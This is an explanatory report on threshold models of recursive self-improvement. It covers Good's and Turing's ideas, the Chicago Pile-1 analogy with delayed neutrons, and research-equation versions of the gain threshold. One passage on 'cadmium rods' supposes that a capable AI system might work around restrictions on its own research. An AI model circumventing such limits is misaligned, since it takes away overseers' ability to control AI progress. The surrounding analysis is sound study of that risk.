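# Critical-threshold models of recursive self-improvement and the quiet period before the threshold

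## Self-improving AI and the idea of a critical point

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI in the research that produces better AI. An AI system that writes training code, designs a chip or runs an experiment helps produce its successor, which then helps produce the next system. Since the 1950s, some researchers have expected this feedback loop to cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and compounding rise in what AI can do. That outcome depends on how strongly each improvement feeds into the next. Some models therefore include a critical threshold, above which improvements compound and below which feedback adds to progress but then fades. Nuclear physics has a similar threshold between a chain reaction that dies away and one that grows.

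The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

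"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, it remains open how much better the new machine will be and how much that will help with the next design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) identified the unstated premise that Good needed and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also showed how the thesis might fail. Beyond some point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but the total gain in intelligence over the first machine would never exceed about 21%.

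Chalmers listed other ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to Good's conclusion but give more practical reasons. Ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something better AI does not supply, such as data, human labour or computing power for experiments.

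This does not refute Good, but it turns his claim of certainty into a question about a quantity, which need not have anything to do with human-level intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that a system well below human level could start the process if it could design sufficiently improved successors, and that the argument does not require a general notion of intelligence. It works for any capacity, such as programming ability, as long as more of that capacity brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it.

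### Turing's piles and Good's critical size

The comparison with a chain reaction is older than Good's article. Turing (1950) used it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* while answering an objection associated with Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He wrote that one could picture a person "injecting" an idea into a machine, which would respond for a while and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also used the example of an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor such as Chicago Pile-1. A neutron that enters a pile of less than critical size causes a disturbance that eventually dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

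Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", like an atomic pile below critical size. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a smallish proportion of minds, which he called "supercritical", an idea may lead to further ideas that form a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but he offered no evidence either way and said that the passage was not meant as a convincing argument.

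This picture describes ideas multiplying inside one mind and does not involve machines designing other machines. But its central number, the average number of new ideas that each idea produces, is also the quantity that matters for self-improving AI, and the threshold is again one.

Good had already combined the two ideas before the famous article, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a paper based on a lecture at IBM. Good supposed that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. But probably no mechanical brain would be really useful "until it is somewhere near to the critical size". If so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. Good therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence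 with general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The idea of a late warning, and of preparing for it, is almost as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's reason for expecting a late warning looks weak today, because AI became useful without an explosion. *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it uses its own AI model, Claude, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, when no AI could build its own successor unaided. Someone who shares Good's view could answer that current systems are useful because they are close to the critical size. Good gave no way to measure how close a system is, so his remark can't settle the question.

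### Gain, threshold and generation time

Suppose that researchers make 100 improvements to an AI system, all of the same size, and that the better system makes 80 more possible. Those 80 lead to 64, the 64 to about 51, and the chain dies out after adding 400 improvements to the original 100. If the first 100 lead to 120 instead, the 120 lead to 144, and each round is larger than the one before.

The gain, k, is the ratio of one round to the previous round. It is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A process is subcritical when k is below the threshold of 1, critical when k equals 1, and supercritical when k is above 1.

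| Round | Improvements at k = 0.8 | At k = 1 | At k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 144 |
| 5 | 33 | 100 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 3,834 |

The table leaves out human researchers, who in a subcritical process keep adding improvements from outside, as neutrons enter Turing's pile. Each batch leads to a dwindling series of further AI-assisted improvements. Progress can be fast under these conditions, but it fades if the researchers stop.

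The gain also has to account for research getting harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a better AI system may work faster than its predecessor and still find less. A gain of 1.2 means that the system finds 20% more improvement than its predecessor did, even after this effect is included.

Whether two improvements are "of the same size" depends on the unit used to measure them. A convenient unit is a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. With that unit, and rounds of equal length, a gain of one gives the same percentage rise every round, which is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises if the gain is above one and falls towards zero if it is below one. Cunningham and colleagues obtain the same three cases from growth equations. They call the accelerating case "self-sustaining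 acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Whether progress looks like an explosion can depend on the unit used to measure it. Chalmers conceded that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The philosopher Ord gives an example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Measuring efficiency avoids some of this problem because efficiency has a natural unit. However, Ord notes that a model of rising efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and doesn't show how intelligent that labour is.

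Estimating how soon improvements will come requires both the gain and the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the feedback loop. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it. There are many such loops, since AI can help design better chips, make the next model cheaper to train, adjust its own weights (the numbers that training sets), or rewrite the software that surrounds it and gives it tools. Some of these loops may take months or years to complete. At a gain of 1.2, the number of improvements per round doubles in a little under four rounds, which is less than four months if a round takes a month and almost four years if it takes a year.

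Shortening the rounds of improvement can also have dramatic effects. Chalmers considered machines that each produce, in two years of their own subjective time, a successor 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Mathematically, there are infinitely many generations within four years, and intelligence and speed become infinite. Chalmers expected physical limits to prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, whereas Chalmers used it for Good's recursive process, whether or not it reaches infinity. Chalmers's broader usage is more helpful here because a rise in capability can be rapid, compounding and extremely consequential while remaining finite.

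A threshold model predicts a quiet period before anything dramatic happens, in which progress looks ordinary. This period includes the time below the threshold, while the pace still depends on outside inputs, and the first stretch above it. At a gain of 1.02, a batch of 100 improvements leads to a batch of 102, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

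People use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses, only some of which involve a threshold. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, distinguished these senses in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. All of them involve some feedback from models' capabilities to the improvement of models. For some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback is enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, with an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

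The confusion has practical effects. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic defined the term as full autonomy and wrote "We are not there yet". A reader of both could reasonably have thought that the company had retreated, although the two accounts were compatible. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the vocabulary since 1965, quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Technical papers have the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 of them and complain that words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used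 for very different ambitions.

The distinction matters because either full automation or a gain above one could occur without the other. An AI system could do all the research on its successor and still find fewer improvements each round, so that the process dies out. People could also go on choosing research directions and judging results while the gain rose above one. Anthropic describes a future rather like this second case, in which efficiency gains compound though humans still set the direction.

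Cunningham's survey quotes Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who in 2025 used the term "critical threshold" for the level of capability at which AI can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They hypothesize that reaching this level would trigger runaway feedback. That may be right, but it is a claim about where the gain passes one, and the definition of "threshold" should not assume it.

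This report follows Ord in using "recursive self-improvement" broadly to mean AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, whether or not people still take part, and whether the gains compound or die out. A narrower definition would prejudge whether the process is above or below the threshold.

### Takeoff and the problem of a late warning

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will go abruptly from roughly human level to far beyond it, while those who expect a slow takeoff think it will get there through years of visible acceleration. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test, which Cunningham quotes, for telling the two apart. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

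A threshold is compatible with either view. If the gain rises slightly above one and each round takes a year, acceleration could be visible long before it becomes extreme. If the gain jumps well above one and the rounds are short, there may be little to see beforehand.

It remains to explain why a model in which feedback continually strengthens would predict ordinary progress until so late, and whether anyone can test such a model before the explosion. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects none may predict the same steady progress for years, so observing that progress would not show which of them is right. Unless their models also make different predictions about something measurable during the quiet period, the evidence that distinguishes them will come only when there is little time left to use it.

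## The comparison with a nuclear pile

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, has become a standard illustration of how a small improvement could turn ordinary progress into an intelligence explosion. Physicists located the pile's critical threshold by measurement before they crossed it, and growth beyond the threshold was slow enough to control by hand. A threshold does not guarantee either advantage, and AI research probably has neither.

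### What happened in December 1942

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Others escape from the pile or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting. The gain, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation.

A team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built the pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer raised k. The team took neutron counts as they built. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. The team tracked a quantity based on the inverse of the count, and could tell from its fall towards zero that the pile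 would become critical at about layer 56. They stopped at layer 57. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept the pile subcritical during construction, and any one strip was enough.

On 2 December the team pulled the last cadmium strip out in steps. After each step the neutron intensity rose and then levelled off, and Fermi predicted where it would settle, according to the eyewitness accounts in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). In mid-afternoon he ordered the strip out another foot and said of the pen tracing the intensity, "It will not level off." The intensity climbed for 28 minutes, until the safety rods went in. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The pile's final output was about half a watt.

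In most retellings, the intensity doubled every two minutes, which over 28 minutes makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. Fermi's report gives a faster rate for the pile with all its cadmium removed, with the intensity doubling about every minute and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. A relaxation time is normally the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7. But Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, explains it as the time to double, which may be the source of the two-minute doubling time. At either rate, the operators had plenty of time to act.

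Fermi's prediction also relied less on theory than it might seem. The plan called for a sphere of about 75 layers. This included a deliberate margin, but Smyth adds that earlier experiments had underestimated k. Builders who trusted the plan and took no neutron counts would have passed the threshold almost twenty layers before they expected to.

### Delayed neutrons

At a k of 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the one before, and doubling takes about 1,150 generations. Most neutrons go from one fission to the next in about a thousandth of a second or less, so the growth would still have been fast if all of them had done so. The pile grew slowly because a small minority of neutrons came from unstable fragments of split atoms, some of which emit a neutron seconds or even minutes after the fission. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and call those released at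 the moment of fission prompt neutrons.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) puts the delayed share of neutrons at 0.6%. Prompt neutrons alone would therefore have given Fermi's pile a k of 0.9946, which is subcritical. A single neutron would start a prompt chain of about 185 neutrons, counting itself, that would die out almost at once. But the fragments left behind would together later emit an average of 1.11 delayed neutrons, each able to start another chain.

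The pile's gain thus depends on what counts as a round. It is 1.0006 if a round is one generation of neutrons, and 1.11 if a round is the wait for the next delayed neutron. If that wait is about ten seconds, a gain of 1.11 implies a doubling in a little over a minute, close to what Fermi measured. Both definitions put the threshold in the same place.

If k rises above about 1.006, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and the pile is "prompt critical". Yudkowsky calculates that a pile with a k of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would have doubled in intensity every tenth of a second. At that rate, a 16,000-fold rise takes 1.4 seconds, which is less than the roughly two seconds the safety rods at Chicago took to go in.

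Fermi stopped about a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. He could do that because he already knew about delayed neutrons. Someone who did not know the physics could not have learned from the subcritical pile's neutron counts that there was a second limit, just over half a percent above the first, beyond which nobody could react in time.

### How Yudkowsky used the pile

Yudkowsky had already used the example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), an essay from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might take off. He argued that a process can repeat the same step, with no discontinuity, and still behave quite differently after a tiny change. At a k of 0.9994, every neutron that enters from outside leads to about 1,700 neutrons in all, and the intensity levels off. At 1.0006, it keeps growing. The pile behaved much the same with 56 layers as with 55,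 so extrapolating from those layers would have given a badly wrong prediction for 57.

The physics is correct, but as an argument about AI it shows only that such a change is possible, and Yudkowsky did not claim more. He called the analogy inexact in 2008, and in 2013 he added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses k mainly to sort opinions. If k is well below one, attempts at self-improvement fizzle. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth over a period that leaves people some chance to react. If prompt k is far above one, there is an intelligence explosion.

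One reader of the 2008 essay objected that the story undercut Yudkowsky's argument, because Fermi had made a precise prediction from a powerful model, whereas Yudkowsky had no comparable model and was warning Hanson not to trust his own. The objection was fair, but the later version of the story makes the missing model its main point. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares point out that the pile had no metal reactor vessel or concrete containment building and stood in the middle of a city. They argue that disaster did not follow because Fermi understood the reaction, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well, so people who keep adding to it may cross a threshold they could not have located.

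The comparison is a good argument against confidence that AI is safely below a threshold, but a weaker argument that there is a threshold to cross. In an imagined dialogue, Yudkowsky and Soares have the wiser speaker say that mathematical models of a self-reinforcing process tend to explode if pushed far enough. Fermi's early work on the pile includes exceptions. His first two arrangements of uranium and graphite, at Columbia University, had an estimated k of 0.87 and then 0.918 even for a pile of unlimited size, so adding layers could not have made either of them critical. He needed purer materials and a better arrangement. Similarly, the fact that AI already helps with AI research does not show that more of the same help will ever bring the gain to one.

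*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tries to clear up a confusion between Yudkowsky's nuclear pile and the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's example is about one pile going from inert to highly reactive as people add material. The progress in explosives was a separate event, and one of the most abrupt jumps in the history of technology. In 1940 no one had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. This jump came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, which release far more energy, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. The nuclear comparison is therefore no reason to expect AI to arrive as suddenly as nuclear weapons did.

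The Chicago pile's neutron count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still below the threshold, so "inert" is too strong a word for it. The kind of growth changed at k = 1, but after 28 minutes above that threshold the pile was producing barely enough power for a small light bulb. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will cross its threshold abruptly needs reasons beyond the comparison with the pile.

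### What the parts correspond to

The natural counterpart of a neutron is a single improvement to an AI system, but improvements, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. As Yudkowsky conceded in the 2008 essay, nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs something new. He suggested that the process, viewed broadly enough, might still show an average multiplication factor. That seems reasonable if progress consists of many small improvements. If it depends on a few large ones, the average will be of little use for predicting what comes next.

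A layer corresponds to anything that raises the gain, such as a more capable model or more computing power for experiments. The comparison is too reassuring, because fission does not add layers to a pile. A pile of 50 layers would have stayed at 50 until somebody added more. But a better AI system can take over more of the research, which may raise the gain again. AI research could therefore approach its threshold partly through its own progress, even if nobody decided to add the last layer.

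Several things could act like cadmium rods by preventing one improvement from leading to another, such as a shortage of computing power, slow human review, or a law against automating certain research. Yudkowsky observes that uranium bricks will not try to push a cadmium rod back out of the pile. Companies, however, have reasons to work around obstacles to their research, and a sufficiently capable AI system might too. A restriction that works today may also fail to hold back the research that better systems make possible.

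The most useful part of the comparison is the delayed neutron, whose counterpart is an improvement that reaches the next system by a slow route, such as a new generation of chips. Yudkowsky calls an AI system "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting access to more existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Ord's point about generation times implies that growth can stay slow even when the total gain is above one, provided that the fast loops cannot sustain themselves without the slow ones.

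The narrow margin at Chicago does not carry over to AI. It was about 0.6% because only about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. If half of all improvement in AI came by slow routes, the total gain would have to reach 2 before the fast half could sustain itself. If every improvement had to wait for the next big training run, there would be no fast route, and growth could compound only once per run. How much warning people would have after the gain passes 1 depends on the split between fast and slow routes, which an estimate of the total gain leaves out.

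### Where the comparison breaks down

Fermi could determine k to a few hundredths of a percent. He knew what neutrons do in uranium and graphite, and his colleagues had built some thirty smaller piles to test the materials. AI research has no comparable theory. Even a good theory is not always enough. Yudkowsky and Soares recall the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes official historians of the US atomic programme, who called even Fermi's experiment a "gamble".

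The pile also had one gain for the whole structure. It contained three main combinations of uranium and graphite, for which Smyth gives k values of 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03 in a pile of unlimited size. Neutrons moved among all three, so a single average, reduced by losses at the surface, determined whether the pile was critical. In AI research, improvements spread less easily from one area to another. A system that writes better code helps with software at once but may do little for the construction of a chip factory. The gain could be above one for some kinds of improvement and well below one for others, and a single average would not show the difference.

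The greatest difference is in the fuel. Even if Fermi's pile had run at half a watt for the full 28 minutes, it would have split fewer than one in ten trillion of its atoms of uranium-235, the form that does most of the splitting. The last fission was as easy as the first, so k stayed at the value set by the control rods. In AI research, each improvement can lower the gain by using up an easy discovery and raise it by providing a better researcher. Fermi's pile had no equivalent of either effect. Whether AI research has a threshold at all depends on which of the two is stronger.

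## Where the threshold comes from in models of AI research

Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation accounts for both better researchers and harder discoveries, which have opposite effects on the rate of progress. Replacing the human researchers in the equation with AI produces the threshold.

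### Jones's equation

With the symbols used here, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), which is easier to interpret.

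The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time have to coordinate and sometimes make the same discovery, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, uses a λ of 0.6 in its modelling study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. At that value, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. Forethought knows of no good evidence for the figure.

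The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% for the same research effort.

If β is positive and effort is constant, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Solving the equation shows that A is eventually proportional to R^(λ/β) · t^(1/β), where t is time. A field that permanently employs 1% more researchers therefore ends up with technology about λ/β percent better. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, ρ, which is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

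Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe a second way to estimate the same ratio. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at ρ times that rate. Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort therefore gives a rough estimate of ρ without separate values for λ and β, though they warn that the result can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

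The threshold derived below is only as reliable as this equation, which is a convenient description of research and not an established law. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US productivity, they could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect. They found a statistically significant effect for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed records, but called the evidence weak because they could not control for other explanations of the correlation.

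### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, and that the computing power available to run it, C, stays fixed. If the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Research effort is then C · A, and Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above one and falls if it is below one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes work by Erdil and colleagues, uses the same argument. Under these assumptions, the gain k equals ρ because AI that is 1% more efficient supplies 1% more research, which eventually makes AI a further ρ% more efficient.

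The result is easier to see if no work is duplicated. Suppose AI has done a million hours of research, and a second million makes it exactly twice as efficient. Doubling the total again takes two million hours, but the AI workforce is now twice as large, so this takes as long as the second million did. The next doubling would have been quicker if the second million hours had more than doubled efficiency, and slower if they had less than doubled it.

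The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

| Doubling | Months at ρ = 0.8 (β = 0.75) | At ρ = 1 (β = 0.6) | At ρ = 1.2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.3 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 3rd | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 10th | 30.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 20th | 86.5 | 12 | 3.2 |

Two of the assumptions behind this result are doubtful. The first is that research needs only labour. Epoch AI points out that experiments probably matter a lot too, and that better software may not much reduce the computing power they need. If so, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration.

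Forethought allows for this by treating research effort as a mixture of labour and computing power, in which 1% more labour gives only α% more effort. With computing power fixed, the condition becomes λα/β > 1. Forethought's central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give a gain of 1.2. If labour were the only input, the same λ and β would give 2.4, so a guess about how much experiments matter halves the gain.

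The other doubtful assumption is that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency gives 1% more AI labour. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. Forethought illustrates the difference with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, on how large a model should be for a given training budget. If researchers find a way to halve a model's size with no loss of capability, it takes half as much compute to run. It takes a quarter as much to train, because the smaller model also needs only half the data. Training efficiency has risen fourfold, but the same chips can run only twice as many copies.

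That would halve the gain. However, the company could also use its cheaper training to build a more capable model, and Forethought argues that this is worth more than the additional copies. The argument is plausible, but it requires a judgement from outside the equation about how many ordinary AI researchers one better researcher is worth.

### Why growth continues below the threshold

At a gain of 0.8, a batch of 100 improvements leads to only 400 more. Yet at the same gain, the AI in the table keeps doubling its efficiency forever, whereas the chain reaction in a nuclear pile below its threshold dies out unless neutrons keep arriving from outside.

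Unlike a neutron, which is gone once it has split an atom, an improved AI system keeps its improvements and continues doing research, even if each discovery takes longer than the last. Under Jones's equation, it always makes another discovery eventually, because each doubling of efficiency makes research harder by the same proportion but never impossible. As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, diminishing returns of this kind can't stop the rise by themselves. This result depends on the equation, and real research may run out of ideas altogether.

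Growth below the threshold can still be fast. For the values in the ρ = 0.8 column, efficiency eventually rises as about the 6.7th power of time, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by about 100. But the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, which is why economists call such growth slower than exponential.

A head start dies away below the threshold. Suppose two AI research programmes are identical except that one receives a single extra improvement that makes its AI 1% more efficient. By the time efficiency has doubled ten times, the lead shrinks to about 0.35% if ρ = 0.8 and grows to 2% if ρ = 1.2. The dwindling series of 100, 80 and 64 improvements describes the effects of such a head start, which add to the progress that would have happened anyway.

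### Four ways to write the condition

In their 2025 work on automating AI research, Eth and Davidson used the ratio r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. It corresponds to λ/β when labour is the only input, or λα/β when experiments matter too. The threshold is r = 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead combines the exponents into a single one, p = 1 + λ − β. The equation with AI labour is then dA/dt = c · A^p, where A is efficiency and c is a constant. If p is one, growth is exponential. If p is one half, efficiency grows with the square of time. If p is above one, growth is faster than exponential and, if the equation is taken literally, efficiency becomes infinite in finite time.

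The exponent p is above one when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before, but p and ρ are not interchangeable. A ρ of 1.2 corresponds to a p of 1.1 when λ is 0.6, and to 1.05 when λ is 0.3. Growth accelerates when the ratio λ/β is above one, and the difference between λ and β determines how much it accelerates with each doubling. Readers can easily confuse the exponent with the ratio because Ord also calls the exponent r.

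Cunningham and colleagues write the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more research effort makes progress 0.6% faster, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort is 0.6, which is λ in Jones's equation. Their threshold is the point at which the product of three quantities equals one:

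- the return to research, ρ;
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capabilities;
- the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The gain is the product of these quantities, because multiplying them follows an improvement once round the feedback loop. If AI does all the research and its labour rises in proportion to its efficiency, the last two quantities multiply to one, so the gain is λ/β. While people still do much of the work, the gain may be far lower. For example, if the return to research, ρ, is 1.2, a 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by 0.3%, and the remaining elasticity is one, the gain is 0.36. A return to research above one is therefore not enough to put AI above the threshold.

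Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as the sum of existing technology's direct effect on further progress, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation, and its indirect effect through AI capabilities. For the fully automated example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is Ord's exponent.

Researchers can tell from the current elasticities whether the process is now above the threshold, without knowing the full equation for how people, AI systems and computing power combine in research. But the elasticities can change, so a gain above one this year does not guarantee a gain above one next year.

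### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the threshold by working out what happens to a small extra improvement. Burtsev measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps are equal percentage savings. The "recursive reproduction number" is χa/σ, with three terms:

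- a is the recursive gain, or how much an extra unit of capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing prevented researchers from using it. It is only one ingredient of the gain k.
- χ is the share of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that survives the development pipeline and reaches a successor system. Burtsev calls it operational closure.
- σ is the hardening of the frontier, or how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances.

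The reproduction number of an epidemic works in the same way. In a simple model, it is the rate at which an infected person infects others divided by the recovery rate. An extra improvement generates others at a rate that depends on χa, and its advantage wears off at a rate that depends on σ, because research gets harder as it advances. If χa is greater than σ, each improvement more than replaces itself before its advantage is gone. In the Jones model with AI labour, χa is λ and σ is β, so the reproduction number is again λ/β.

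Suppose that a is 0.8, χ is 0.75 and σ is 0.5, so the reproduction number is 1.2. If the AI proposes changes faster than staff can check them, and χ drops to 0.5, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. The process is then below the threshold, although the AI is as capable as before.

The term χ is the most useful addition to the economists' version because it separates what AI contributes from how autonomous it is. Burtsev points out that χ can be high even when many people are involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous process whose results fail evaluation or never reach the next model. It may also fall as the volume of AI research grows, because human review and experimental capacity are limited.

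The four conditions agree when AI does all the research and its labour rises in proportion to its efficiency:

| Version | Threshold | Value at λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio r (Eth and Davidson) | λ/β = 1 | 1.2 |
| Exponent p (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*) | 1 + λ − β = 1 | 1.1 |
| Product of elasticities (Cunningham and colleagues) | ρ × the two other elasticities = 1 | 1.2 |
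| Reproduction number (Burtsev) | χa/σ = 1 | 1.2 |

The first three versions are based on Jones's equation or generalise it, and Burtsev's includes it as a special case, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI research has such a threshold.

### Speed and gain

Suppose a company doubles the computing power its AI researchers run on. If λ is 0.6 and labour is the only input, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. In the ρ = 0.8 column of the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes 7.9 months instead of 12, and the second takes 8.8 instead of 13.3. Each doubling still takes 11% longer than the one before. C multiplies the growth rate without changing the exponent on A, so it doesn't affect the gain.

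In Burtsev's model, too, a faster pace of research does not move the threshold. It increases the rate at which an improvement leads to others and the rate at which its advantage wears off by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The delay before an improvement becomes useful also leaves the threshold where it is, although it affects how fast growth is below and above it.

A company that increases its computing power every year could therefore see progress speed up even with a gain of 0.8. Progress would start to slow once computing power stopped growing, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining. Someone who saw only the rate of progress could not tell whether AI research was above the threshold.

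Speed and gain are probably harder to separate in a company than in the equations. Burtsev notes that more computing power can raise the gain if it makes AI more useful for research or lets more of AI's contributions reach the next model. If a company has a backlog of promising AI-generated ideas and too few chips to test them, buying chips would raise both χ and the speed.

The threshold also does not correspond to a particular level of intelligence. Burtsev compares four scenarios, with illustrative values, that start at the same capability, have the same χ and σ, and differ only in a. By Burtsev's formulas, their initial reproduction numbers are about 0.13, 0.75, 1.5 and 3.75, so two start below the threshold and two above it. In the scenario that starts at 0.75, the reproduction number later rises slightly above one, then falls back below one well before the system reaches the level Burtsev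 labels artificial general intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate, so AI could in principle pass the threshold by becoming very good at optimising training code while its ability to do most other jobs improved at an ordinary pace.

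### When computing power is part of the loop

All the versions so far hold computing power fixed, but better AI also earns money, which companies spend on more chips. Erdil and colleagues show how much this can matter in a simple model of a whole economy. Capital, such as machines and computers, does the research, and the economy reinvests part of its output in more capital. Growth accelerates if the return to research plus capital's share of output, α, exceeds one (this α is different from Forethought's). With an α of 0.4, a return to research above 0.6 is enough.

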